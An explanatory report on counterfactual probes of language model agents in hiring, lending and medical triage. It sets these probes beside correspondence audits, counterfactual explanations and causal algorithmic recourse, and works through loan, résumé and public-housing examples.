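# Counterfactual probes of language model agents in hiring, lending and triage, with and without causal models

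## What a counterfactual probe does and which questions it can be asked

In a counterfactual probe, an evaluator changes one thing in a case, submits both versions to an automated decision-maker and compares the two decisions. This report covers probes of language model agents. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text in response to a written input, called the prompt. It becomes an agent when someone sets it up to make or trigger decisions, often over several steps and with tools such as a database or a calculator.

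Lenders and recruiters already use such agents. The Canadian bank TD (2026) announced its first in May, for mortgages and home equity credit. According to Banking Exchange's *TD Launches Agentic AI to Improve Real Estate Secured Lending*, the agent sorts the client's documents, extracts the key figures, calculates income, checks the result against bank policy and writes a memo for a human underwriter. In hiring, Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a field experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, in which a voice agent interviewed some applicants instead of a recruiter. Humans still assessed the interviews and chose whom to hire. AI is also entering medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency or by the care they need. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, reports that an AI tool in the English health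 service's app will send patients to a family doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department. The government expects it to reach 200,000 patients in the first year and every user by April 2028. The same test applies whether or not the tool uses a language model to sort patients. At TD and in the recruiting experiment, a person makes the final decision, so a probe there would measure what the agent gives that person, which may differ from the applicant's outcome.

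Evaluators usually test these systems with black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. A counterfactual probe needs no more than this. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, mention several reasons companies have for limiting access, including trade secrets, the privacy of other people in the data and the fear that applicants will game the system. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that audits of the leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access, and they argue that auditors should also get the model's weights, its internal activations and the developer's documentation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an informative audit needs, partly because an auditor can easily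 query an AI system many times. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

### One probe, step by step

A probe starts with a base prompt, which contains everything the agent would receive in use: the lender's or employer's instructions, the application and the form the answer should take. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hiring, lending and triage decisions, uses synthetic profiles in its base prompts and collects two outputs for each profile. The first is a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to advance a candidate. The second is a graded score, from 0 to 100 for a candidate's quality or from 1 to 5 for a loan's interest tier or a patient's urgency. The score is useful because an edit to the prompt can change it without changing the decision.

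The prompt edit comes next. The evaluator changes one element of the prompt and leaves the rest exactly as it was. In AgentFairBench the element is the applicant's name, which has six versions, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. Changing one element may require several edits. If a loan file states the applicant's income on the form and again in a covering letter, the evaluator has to change both. Otherwise the file contradicts itself, and the probe measures the agent's reaction to the contradiction.

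The evaluator then runs each version many times, because language models often choose their words with some randomness and the same prompt can yield an approval on one run and a refusal on the next. If an agent approves a given application with probability π, two runs of the unchanged text will disagree with probability 2π(1 − π). For an applicant whom the agent approves seven times in ten, that is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent. An evaluator who ran each version of that application once and saw the decision change would have learned very little. A single pair of runs is much more informative when the agent nearly always accepts or nearly always refuses the applicant.

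Last is the comparison. For one application, the natural quantity is the approval rate under the edited prompt minus the approval rate under the base prompt. For a collection of applications there are two common summaries, and they can disagree. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes after the edit:

flip rate = (number of cases where the edited decision differs from the base decision) ÷ (number of cases)

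The flip rate is the share of decisions that change in either direction when the text is edited. The difference in overall approval rates keeps the direction but lets opposite changes cancel. If an edit turns ten refusals into approvals and ten approvals into refusals among 200 applicants, the approval rates are equal and the flip rate is 10 percent. An evaluator can use the difference in approval rates to look for a consistent advantage. To find out whether the edited words matter at all, the evaluator should also check the flip rate, after allowing for flips that happen by chance.

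### The correspondence audit

Economists ran this kind of test on human employers long before anyone ran it on software. In a correspondence audit, the researcher submits applications that differ only in a cue such as the applicant's name. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh.

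Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American names, a ratio of about 1.5. The estimated benefit of a White name equaled that of eight more years of work experience. Stronger credentials raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for résumés with White names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for those with African-American names.

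The random draw makes these figures persuasive. Surveys of real workers cannot settle whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that the surveys don't record, and any of these might explain the gap. Earlier audits sent matched pairs of trained actors to interviews, but no two people are alike in every respect, and the actors knew the purpose of the study. A résumé with a randomly drawn name avoids both problems. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that this method strictly measures the effect of the name, since they did not assign race and some employers may have missed the racial cue.

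The résumé experiment revealed little about any single employer. No applicant got a callback for 83 percent of the advertisements, and the difference between names appeared only in the average over many firms. An economist can't show a manager the same résumé twenty times and erase the manager's memory after each reading, but an evaluator with access to a model can do nearly the same thing. A probe can therefore study one decision-maker, or even one application, while the older method needed many employers.

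### The counterfactual explanation

Counterfactual explanations, the other precursor of these probes, came out of a legal argument over whether European data protection law gives people a right to have automated decisions explained. Wachter and colleagues proposed telling the refused person what would have changed the result, without explaining the system's inner workings. Their example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. In general form, a counterfactual explanation is a statement that the system returned score p because variables V had certain values, and that it would have returned p′ had V taken other values "and all other variables had remained constant".

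An auditor picks the edit and watches the decision. Here the search runs the other way: the analyst picks the decision and looks for the smallest edit that produces it. For a model f, an applicant with features x and a desired output y′, Wachter and colleagues look for a nearby x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d measures how far the altered applicant lies from the real one. They raise the weight λ until the output comes close enough to the target. As a first choice for d they suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, because this tends to alter a few features and leave the others alone.

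They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test. For the two Black students among their five examples, the smallest change that would produce an average predicted score altered the test result and changed the student's race to White. This is direct evidence that the network's output depended on race. But they note that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the dependencies behind the decision.

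Wachter and colleagues argue that we can say what a system's output depends on without knowing what causes what in the world. They start from a form of statement used in the philosophy of knowledge, that if q were false, S would not believe p. For example, someone might trust a person because that person is a Capricorn. Without the star sign, the trust would disappear, and this is true even though star signs have no bearing on honesty. Such statements, they write, "only describe S's beliefs, which need not reflect reality". The same reasoning applies when a system's output takes the place of the belief.

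The claim is sound, but it covers less than the loan example suggests. "If your income had been £45,000" can mean that the form had said £45,000, or that the applicant had earned £45,000. The first question can be answered knowing only how the system works. On the second reading, someone who earned 50% more would probably also have had different savings, and perhaps a different job and address, and the form would have reported those too. Wachter and colleagues concede that their method treats the variables as independent. They defend this on the grounds that the explanations help people find mistakes in their data, and that an accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to a lay reader. The defence works well for mistakes, since a clerk can correct a wrong income figure without changing anything else about the applicant. It is weaker for another purpose they name, advising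 people how to get a better decision next time.

### A small causal model

A structural causal model makes the two readings precise. It is a set of equations saying how each variable is produced from its causes and from unobserved background factors. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use one with a salary, a bank balance and a loan decision. Drawn as a diagram, it has three arrows: from salary to balance, from salary to decision, and from balance to decision. People in this world save 30 percent of their salary, so

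balance = 0.3 × salary + background

where "background" stands for whatever else affects a person's savings. The lender's rule grants the loan if salary + 5 × balance exceeds $225,000.

The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The rule gives 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, and the lender refuses the loan. In the savings equation, 30 percent of the salary accounts for $22,500 of the savings, so this person's background term is the remaining $2,500, which came from elsewhere.

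An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the effects follow. In the equations, the chosen value replaces the line that normally produces the variable, and the other lines stay the same. Suppose the applicant gets a $12,000 raise, which brings the salary to $87,000. The background term belongs to the person, so it stays at $2,500, and the balance rises to $28,600. The rule now gives 87,000 + 143,000 = 230,000, and the lender approves. This is the total effect of the raise, meaning the change in the decision when one attribute changes and everything it influences changes with it.

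The direct effect is the change in the decision when one input changes and all others are held fixed. If the salary rises to $87,000 and the balance stays at $25,000, the rule gives 212,000 and the lender still refuses. So the same raise has no direct effect on this decision, although its total effect reverses it. Effects follow only the direction of the arrows. If a relative pays money into the account, the balance goes up but the salary does not, because no arrow runs from balance to salary.

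### Three questions

An evaluator who edits a prompt may have any of three questions in mind:

1. Does the output depend on this piece of the prompt?
2. Would the decision differ if the person's attribute differed, with all that follows from it?
3. What could the person change to be accepted?

An evaluator can answer the question about the prompt directly with a probe. Rewriting the salary line of the loan file while leaving the balance line alone gives the direct effect of the salary as written. In the example, the evaluator would correctly find that adding $12,000 to that line changes nothing, but would be wrong to conclude that a $12,000 raise would not help the applicant.

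The question about the person's attribute comes up most often with sex and race. Swapping the name on a résumé leaves the schools, employers and gaps between jobs unchanged, but some of those might have differed had the same person been born a man instead of a woman. Morla and colleagues describe their benchmark as a name substitution in the manner of Bertrand and Mullainathan, which changes a surface sign of group membership, and they make no claim about a counterfactual on the attribute itself in a causal model. The effect of the name swap and the total effect of being a woman can even have opposite signs. Suppose an agent slightly favours women's names but heavily penalises career breaks, in a country where women take most of the breaks. A name swap would show an advantage for women, while the total effect of being a woman would be a disadvantage. The swap is the right test for a complaint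 that the agent reacts to the name itself, but a complaint about how the whole procedure treats women requires the total effect.

Recourse is a change a refused person could make that would reverse the decision, so it also depends on what people are able to do. Nobody can become younger, for example. When a person changes one part of their life, other parts change in response, so questions about recourse depend on the total effects of an action. Karimi and colleagues argue that advice taken directly from a counterfactual explanation can demand needless effort or fail to win approval.

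Unlike the other two questions, the question about the prompt is not subject to confounding. An effect is confounded when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If a lender's records show more approvals for applicants called Emily than for applicants called Lakisha, the name may have affected the decisions, or the two groups may have had different incomes. In a probe, the evaluator chooses which name goes in each version and keeps the rest of the file the same, so nothing about the applicant determines which name appears. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to assign names at random across thousands of résumés to balance everything else on average. The evaluator of a model holds everything else equal in each pair and only has to average out the model's own randomness.

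This holds only if the edit is the only difference. Morla and colleagues submit each decision as a separate request, so the model's input never includes the other versions of a profile. If an earlier answer stayed in the conversation, or the provider replaced the model during the test, something besides the name would have changed.

An evaluator can type any balance next to any salary in the prompt, but no number of runs will show what balance this applicant would have had with a higher salary. The 30 percent in the savings equation describes how people save, so it has to come from data about people. Confounding is a problem again here, because people from rich families may have both better-paid jobs and fuller accounts. If so, the records overstate what a raise would add to anyone's savings. Karimi and colleagues can work out the result for an individual only by assuming that the causal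 model has no hidden common causes of this kind and that its equations are fully known. For a loan file with two numbers, that means getting one equation right. A résumé lists schools, employers, dates, gaps and hobbies, and the evaluator would need an equation for every one that the attribute affects.

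## What recourse theory says goes wrong without a causal model

Early methods for finding recourse used no equations for the applicant's life at all. They treated the applicant as a list of features, such as income and debt, and looked for the most similar list that the system would accept. Karimi and colleagues write this search as

minimise dist(x, x_F) over x, subject to h(x) ≠ h(x_F) and x ∈ P

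where x_F is the refused applicant, h is the decision rule, dist measures how much two applicants differ, and P is an optional set of plausible applicants. This is Wachter and colleagues' search with the change of decision as a fixed requirement.

The result can be useless as advice, as it was for the two Black law students whose nearest counterfactual changed their race. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restricted the search to things a person can do. They look for the cheapest action a:

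minimise cost(a; x) over a, subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here f is the decision rule, +1 means approval, and A(x) is the set of actions open to this applicant, which could include gaining a doctorate but not losing one. For rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, the search either finds the easiest action or proves that none exists. The proof is useful to an auditor because Wachter and colleagues' method can't show that an applicant has no recourse. If it returns a change of race, the applicant may still have another way to be accepted.

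American lenders must send a notice to people they refuse. Ustun and colleagues suggest that lenders add a list of actions that would reverse the decision. In an invented example, one option is for the applicant to go from five credit cards to three, and another is to reduce current debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

The expression x + a adds the action to the applicant's features, changing only the features the action targets. This is a problem because paying off $2,250 of debt may well also empty a savings account.

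### The loan example in full

The applicant in the loan example, with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank, falls 25,000 short of the 225,000 that the rule salary + 5 × balance requires. (A total exactly at the threshold has to count as an approval, as it does for Ustun and colleagues, because the solution below lands on it.)

If salary and balance are unrelated, an extra dollar of salary adds one to the total and an extra dollar in the bank adds five. The applicant could get the loan with a salary of $100,000 or with a balance of $30,000. Karimi and colleagues measure distance by dividing each change by the range of that feature in the population, which makes a balance of $30,000 the nearest counterfactual.

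But in this world balance = 0.3 × salary + a personal constant, which for this applicant is $2,500. An extra dollar of salary also puts 30 cents in the bank, so it adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the total. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, as long as the balance is allowed to follow:

- With the salary edited alone, the total is 85,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 210,000, and the lender refuses.
- If the balance follows, it rises to 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000. The total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, and the lender approves.

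The calculation that ends at 210,000 answers the question about the prompt, and the one that ends at 225,000 answers the question about the person's attribute. Answering the recourse question also requires comparing the raise with everything else the applicant could do. Karimi and colleagues' search selects the raise because, by their measure, adding $5,000 to the account takes about twice as much effort.

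Someone who followed the other piece of advice and found a job paying $100,000 would also get the loan. Their balance would rise to $32,500 and their total to 262,500, far above the threshold. But their raise would be two and a half times as large as necessary.

### When the advice is guaranteed to work

Karimi and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions behind the search for x + a. The first is that the differences between the applicant and the nearest counterfactual can serve as a list of actions, so that an applicant who makes those changes will match the counterfactual. The second is that a nearer counterfactual always takes less effort to reach.

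The list of actions is right if the features do not influence each other, or if the person keeps all the other features fixed while making the change. Keeping them fixed can also take effort. To get a raise and keep the same bank balance, our applicant would have to spend the additional savings, and the cost function does not count that effort.

Their Proposition 3.1 gives the exact condition. Acting on the changed features is guaranteed to produce the counterfactual if and only if those features have no descendants, meaning no other features that they influence directly or through a chain. The proof follows from how the causal model updates each feature. A feature that the person acts on takes its new value. Any other feature i becomes

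new value = old value + f_i(new causes) − f_i(old causes)

where f_i is the equation that produces feature i from its causes. If nothing the person changed is among those causes, directly or indirectly, the last two terms cancel and the feature stays put. Otherwise it generally moves, and the person ends up somewhere other than the counterfactual.

An applicant who ends up somewhere other than the counterfactual may still be approved, as the $100,000 salary shows, but by the proposition approval is no longer guaranteed. In the loan example the side effect helps, because savings rise with salary and the rule rewards savings. Karimi and colleagues also give an example where the side effect may hurt. A team that grows rice moves its field uphill because a counterfactual recommends a higher altitude, but the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of height, and the predicted yield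 may not improve at all.

Their replacement is to search over interventions:

minimise cost(A; x_F) over A, subject to h(x_new) ≠ h(x_F)

where x_new is what the causal model predicts for this person after the set of actions A, worked out as in the loan calculation. If the causal model is correct, the cheapest intervention never costs more than acting on the nearest counterfactual, since the search could have chosen that action as well.

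They also distinguish features a person cannot change at all from features a person can change only indirectly. A credit score belongs to the second group, since nobody can set it directly but it changes when savings do. Ustun and colleagues' version cannot represent this second group, because without causal links a feature changes only if someone acts on it.

On a German credit dataset, the older method recommended that a 32-year-old man asking for 1,938 in credit over 24 months wait six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for 800 less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. Over 50 refused applicants, following the older method's advice took on average 39 percent more effort with one type of classifier and 65 percent more with another. Karimi and colleagues calculated these differences inside a causal model they had drawn themselves and fitted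 with linear regression. The figures therefore depend on that model being right, since no applicant tried the advice.

### From features to actions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, reach a similar conclusion from law and lending practice. In their example, a lender considers income and length of employment, and an applicant learns that a higher income would have secured the loan. The applicant could raise their income in at least two ways, which have opposite effects on length of employment. Moving to a better-paid job resets it to zero, so the lender may refuse again. Staying and waiting for a raise increases it, so a smaller raise than the explanation stated may be enough.

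The applicant may not know that length of employment affects the decision. An explanation that lists only the features to change does not identify the ones that must stay the same.

Barocas and colleagues name three other assumptions. One is that training data alone can show how to compare changes in different features. The usual methods compare a change in income with a change in years of employment by how much each varies in that data. One lender's data might then equate a year of work with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the same person would get different advice from each. Neither figure measures how hard the change is for that person. Karimi and colleagues' cost measure has the same weakness. It rates adding $5,000 to a bank balance as twice the effort of getting a $10,000 raise, even for an applicant whose relative would give them the $5,000.

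Explanations also leave out the rest of the applicant's life. A person who needs a new job for its health insurance will not stay in the old one to qualify for a loan. Explanations also rest on the assumptions that the decision rule stays the same, that moving further in the recommended direction never hurts, and that the only outcomes are yes and no. A learned rule might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, so staying longer could hurt an applicant. Lenders also set interest rates, and the changes that get someone a high-rate loan may differ from those that get them a low-rate one.

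A causal model fixes only some of these problems. It can represent the side effects of changing jobs, but not how much the applicant minds the change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows that a true reason for refusal can also fail as advice on purely logical grounds, when several rules each deny the request.

### When the equations are only estimates

In practice, the lender doesn't know the savings equation. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that, unless the changed features have no descendants, recourse cannot in general be guaranteed without knowing the true equations, whatever the amount and type of data.

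Their proof uses two causal models that cannot be distinguished with any dataset. In simplified form, suppose each person has a hidden number that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to K. In the first model, people in certain circumstances have a feature equal to their hidden number. In the second, the feature equals K minus that number. Both models predict the same population statistics, and even the same results from a randomised experiment. Now suppose the record of a person in other circumstances shows that their hidden number is 0. If they had been in the first set of circumstances instead, their feature would have been 0 under the first model and K under the second. Finding out which model is right would require observing the same person in both situations.

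To see how much a wrong equation matters, they simulated loan applicants with seven variables, including income, savings, education and loan amount. Because they had written the true equations, they could check whether each piece of advice would have led to approval.

| Equations used to produce the advice | Linear classifier | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true ones | 100% | 100% | 100% |
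| Estimated as straight lines | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| Estimated as flexible curves | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Averaged over many possible curves, with a safety margin | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the linear classifier, four out of five applicants who followed the advice from the straight-line model would have been refused again. That advice required almost the same effort as the correct advice, so the amount of effort would not have shown that it was wrong. The damage was much smaller with the other two classifiers.

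Averaging over many possible equations restored the success rate but required somewhat more effort from applicants. Karimi and colleagues also tried a method that makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who resemble the applicant in every feature the action does not affect, and it succeeded in 94 to 100 percent of cases. But both methods used the correct causal diagram, and the simulation had no hidden common causes. An analyst working with real applicants has to assume that both conditions hold.

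### Being accepted and being qualified

Everything so far concerns the lender's decision, but a lender makes that decision to find applicants who will repay, just as an employer wants someone who can do the job. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, point out that an action can change the prediction without changing what the system is trying to predict. In their example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. Taking cough drops makes a visitor more likely to be let in but doesn't change the chance that they are infected.

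The causal method of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera does not prevent this. It models how the applicant's features affect each other and the decision, but it leaves out the outcome itself. König and colleagues add the outcome Y to the causal model and look for the cheapest action a for which

P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x)

reaches a chosen level, where do(a) means that the person carries out the action and x is the person's current record.

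König and colleagues compared the methods in simulations. In one, an employer predicted programming skill from university degrees, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Both the nearest-counterfactual method and the earlier causal method recommended that applicants polish their GitHub profiles, but almost none who did so became qualified. The new method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. That takes more effort, and an applicant who only wants the job may prefer to polish the profile. König and colleagues allow that fooling a system can be justified if the system itself does something morally questionable.

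Advice designed only to get people accepted is also less reliable. Other models trained on the same data to similar accuracy mostly rejected people who had followed it.

A related problem arises when the advice itself changes the data. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) imagine an employer that tells many rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub. The applicants install a tool that makes automatic contributions every day, so activity stops indicating skill. When the employer retrains its model, the new model gives activity less weight and rejects applicants who followed the advice. The paper calls advice performatively valid if it still works after the model has been retrained on data from people who followed it.

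König and colleagues' main finding is that advice is at risk when it relies on effects of the outcome instead of causes. For example, a master's degree makes someone a better engineer, while GitHub activity is an effect of being one. In a test based on data about college grades, retraining the model cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed the nearest-counterfactual or earlier causal advice by nearly 80 percentage points, but did not change the rate for people who had followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to act on, and they simulated the applicants' responses with an assumed causal diagram, so the size of the drop can't be used to predict what would happen at a real college.

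Even advice to act on a cause can fail. In one of their examples, 55 percent of people with a degree are qualified, and the employer accepts them all. It rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who tend to be less able to work on their own. If these people follow advice to get a degree, about 18 percent of them become qualified, but the model can't distinguish them from everyone else with a degree. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, fewer than half of the people with this profile are qualified, and the retrained model rejects all of them, including those who never needed advice.

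### What carries over to probes of language models

Most of these failures come from misjudging how a change in the applicant's life would change the application form. A probe edits only the form, so measuring its effect doesn't require a causal model of the applicant's life. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this precise by giving each feature two variables, its true value in the world and the value entered into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can change the entered value without changing the true one. To calculate how that change affects the output, the analyst needs to know only that the inputs cause the output, not how features such as salary and savings affect each other in the world.

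Holding the rest of the file fixed is the correct way to find out what an output depends on, not a simplification. Letting other inputs change along with the one being tested would give wrong answers. Janzing and colleagues consider a function that uses one input and ignores another, with data in which the two are always equal. A method that fills in the missing input with values that usually accompany the known one will assign relevance to the ignored input. Suppose, for example, that a lending agent looks only at salary, and everyone's savings rise with their salary. An evaluator who raises the savings balance in the file and lets the salary rise too will see more approvals and wrongly conclude that the agent uses the balance.

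The recourse researchers largely agree. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera still recommend counterfactual explanations for auditing a model's fairness and robustness, though they prefer to call them "contrastive". Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues accept in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) that treating features as independent may be appropriate for analysing how a classifier behaves, but not for predicting the effects of what people do. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) illustrates the difference with car insurance. Careful drivers tend to own minivans, so an insurer's model learns to charge minivan owners less. An auditor should know that the price depends on the type of car, but a customer should not buy a minivan to get the lower price. The purchase would not make the customer drive more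 carefully, and a retrained model might no longer give the discount.

So the critique refutes two ways of reading a claim about what the output depends on, but not the claim itself. Suppose a loan agent refuses a file with a salary of $75,000 and approves it with $100,000 when nothing else changes. This shows that the agent's decision depends on the stated salary. To claim that this person would have been approved had they earned $100,000, an evaluator must also know what would have happened to their savings, their job and anything else in the file. To advise the person to find a job that pays $100,000, the evaluator must know all this and also which actions are open to the person, how difficult they are, and whether the same agent will still be making decisions when the person reapplies. Evaluators rarely know the causal equations outside simulations, which is one reason to build benchmarks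 from a known causal model.

The mistake can hide unfairness as well as exaggerate it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe two groups with the same average income, but incomes vary twice as much in one as in the other. A lender approves everyone above the average. The rule doesn't use group membership, so a probe that swaps the group in the file would correctly show no direct effect. But refused people in the more varied group are on average twice as far below the threshold, so they have to raise their income by twice as much to get the loan. The probe would miss this difference in how hard it is to recover from a refusal.

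Some of the warnings apply even to the narrow claim about the output. A probe describes the version of the agent that the evaluator tested, and a provider can replace a language model at any time. It also covers only the values tried. In the loan example, the evaluator could not have predicted the approval at $100,000 from the refusal at $85,000. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the information. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures influence by removing one piece of information at a time, so it counts information as having no influence if it only supports an answer the model would have given anyway.

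Changing a salary in Ustun and colleagues' formula means changing one number, but an evaluator can state a higher salary in a letter in many ways. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that "the effect" of such a change is not well defined unless all the wordings produce the same result.

### What the model fills in

A loan formula uses only the information it receives, so savings cannot affect its result if the form has no box for them. A language model may infer information that is missing. When an evaluator raises the salary in a file that doesn't mention savings, the model may infer that the applicant is richer in other ways too, and the probe would then change more than the salary.

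Simulated shopping provides direct evidence of this. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play a customer looking at a grocery product. They set the price of each of 40 products at eleven levels, from zero to twice the normal price, and asked the model to fill in details the prompt had left blank. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for the competing product and a later expiry date.

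This affected the simulated decisions. About 1,000 human participants bought less as the price rose, as expected. The model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even when the price of zero was excluded, probably because the model treated a low price as a sign that prices were low everywhere or that the product was about to expire. Adding demographic details about the customer improved the results but did not remove the problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research with language models, also describes models reconstructing the whole scenario around a treatment when it changes.

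The model's guesses about things the text leaves out do not confound the claim that the output depends on the edited words. The evaluator still chose those words, and any guess the model makes because of them is part of how they affect the output. But the guesses change what "everything else held fixed" means, because the evaluator has fixed only the rest of the text and not what the model infers from it and the edit. A result that looks like the effect of salary alone may be the combined effect of salary and guessed savings, seniority and education.

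Gui and Toubia's results give good reason to doubt that these guesses can replace a causal model and let a simple edit reveal the total effect. The model's guess about the price a customer paid last time changed with today's price, even though today's price cannot affect an earlier one. The model was following associations, which run in both directions, whereas the effects of an intervention run only from cause to effect. Similarly, a gift from a relative increases the balance without changing the salary, but a language model given a large balance and no salary might well guess that the salary is large.

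Stating every field does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose the loan file is edited to raise the salary to $85,000 and leave the balance at $25,000. At that salary the savings equation predicts $25,500 before the personal constant, so the edit changes the constant from plus $2,500 to minus $500. The applicant now appears to save slightly less than is typical for their salary, rather than more. The lender's formula does not use this difference, but it could make a language model less likely to approve the loan.

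Language models may also do this in lending or hiring, but that is an inference. Gui and Toubia studied a model from 2024 that had to fill in the details of a shopper and a shop from a few lines of text, and a full loan file leaves far fewer details to fill in. However, they argue formally that better models will not solve the problem as long as the prompt is ambiguous. Their remedy, telling the model about the experiment and which variable is being changed, improved the results for every model they tested. It suits simulations meant to predict what people would do. It may work less well in an audit of how an agent handles ordinary applications, because an agent told that it is in an experiment may behave differently.

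An evaluator can use their diagnostic instead. After running the probe, the evaluator gives the model each version of the file in a separate conversation and asks it to estimate things the file does not mention, such as savings or years of experience. If the estimates differ between versions, the report on the probe should describe the result as the effect of the edited words and whatever the model infers from them. If the estimates match, it is more plausible that the result is the effect of the edited words alone, though answers to a direct question may not reveal what the model assumed when it made the decision.

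## When several reasons each suffice for a refusal

When an edit leaves a decision unchanged, the edited fact may still have been a reason for it. Take a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Federal rules bar a family whose net assets exceed $100,000, and a separate rule bars a family that owns a home it could live in. If this family is over the asset limit and owns such a home, and nothing else stands in its way, an evaluator can produce four versions of the application:

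| Assets above the limit | Owns a suitable home | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refused |
| No | Yes | Refused |
| Yes | No | Refused |
| No | No | Approved |

The top row shows the real application. Lowering only the assets or removing only the home still leads to a refusal, because the other fact is enough on its own. Two probes that each edit one fact would therefore show no effect for either, although the refusal rests entirely on these two facts. A decision like this, with more than one sufficient reason, is called overdetermined.

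More runs would not help, because the zero is not due to chance. The decision would have been the same if this fact alone had been different. But an auditor usually wants to know whether the fact counted against the family, and it would be wrong to conclude from the zero that it did not.

The evaluator can find out by starting from the approved version in the bottom row. Putting back either the assets or the home alone produces a refusal, so each fact is sufficient for a refusal and neither is necessary.

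In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on decisions that language models made themselves. In one task, eight models (four of them the same OpenAI model with different amounts of reasoning) matched 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisers, using 18 facts about each client. To test necessity, they changed one fact to a very different value and measured how often the choice of adviser changed. To test sufficiency, they kept one fact, replaced the other 17 with "unknown" and measured how often the choice stayed the same. Among the facts that the models named as most important, the two tests' rankings agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.35, so which fact seemed to matter most would often depend on which test an evaluator ran.

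The sufficiency test has its own weakness, because a client file with 17 unknowns is unusual and a model may react to the gaps. Pawar and colleagues avoided blanks in the adviser task's necessity test for this reason. An evaluator can often do the same in the sufficiency test by filling in harmless values, such as assets below the limit.

The choice of replacement value can also hide an effect. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) call part of a case a necessary reason if every way of changing it would change the decision. They show that some decisions have no necessary reason. Their example is a program that chooses an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. If the friend likes reading, the program chooses the cinema on a freezing or mild day and the beach on a hot day. An evaluator who only changed "freezing" to "mild"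 would conclude that the temperature makes no difference.

### When a true reason is not enough

An explanation of an overdetermined refusal can also be true but incomplete. Arunkumar V gave Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, the housing case, the rules and the refusal. The model correctly explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit, and it cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

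In this work, a reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are. An explanation is recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. For example, advising a student who wants a particular grant to apply for a different kind of aid gives them no recourse.

An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason for the refusal. This follows from a known result in logic about hitting sets, which are sets that contain at least one member of every set on a list. Here, each set on the list contains the facts that make up one reason. If an explanation misses a reason entirely, that reason still guarantees a refusal whatever the person does about the cited facts. If it cites a changeable fact from every reason, the facts that stay the same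 no longer guarantee a refusal, so some change to the cited ones leads to approval.

The two reasons for refusing the family, its assets and its home, have no fact in common, so an explanation that gives only one of them always fails. When all the reasons for a refusal share a fact, giving any one of them is enough to explain it.

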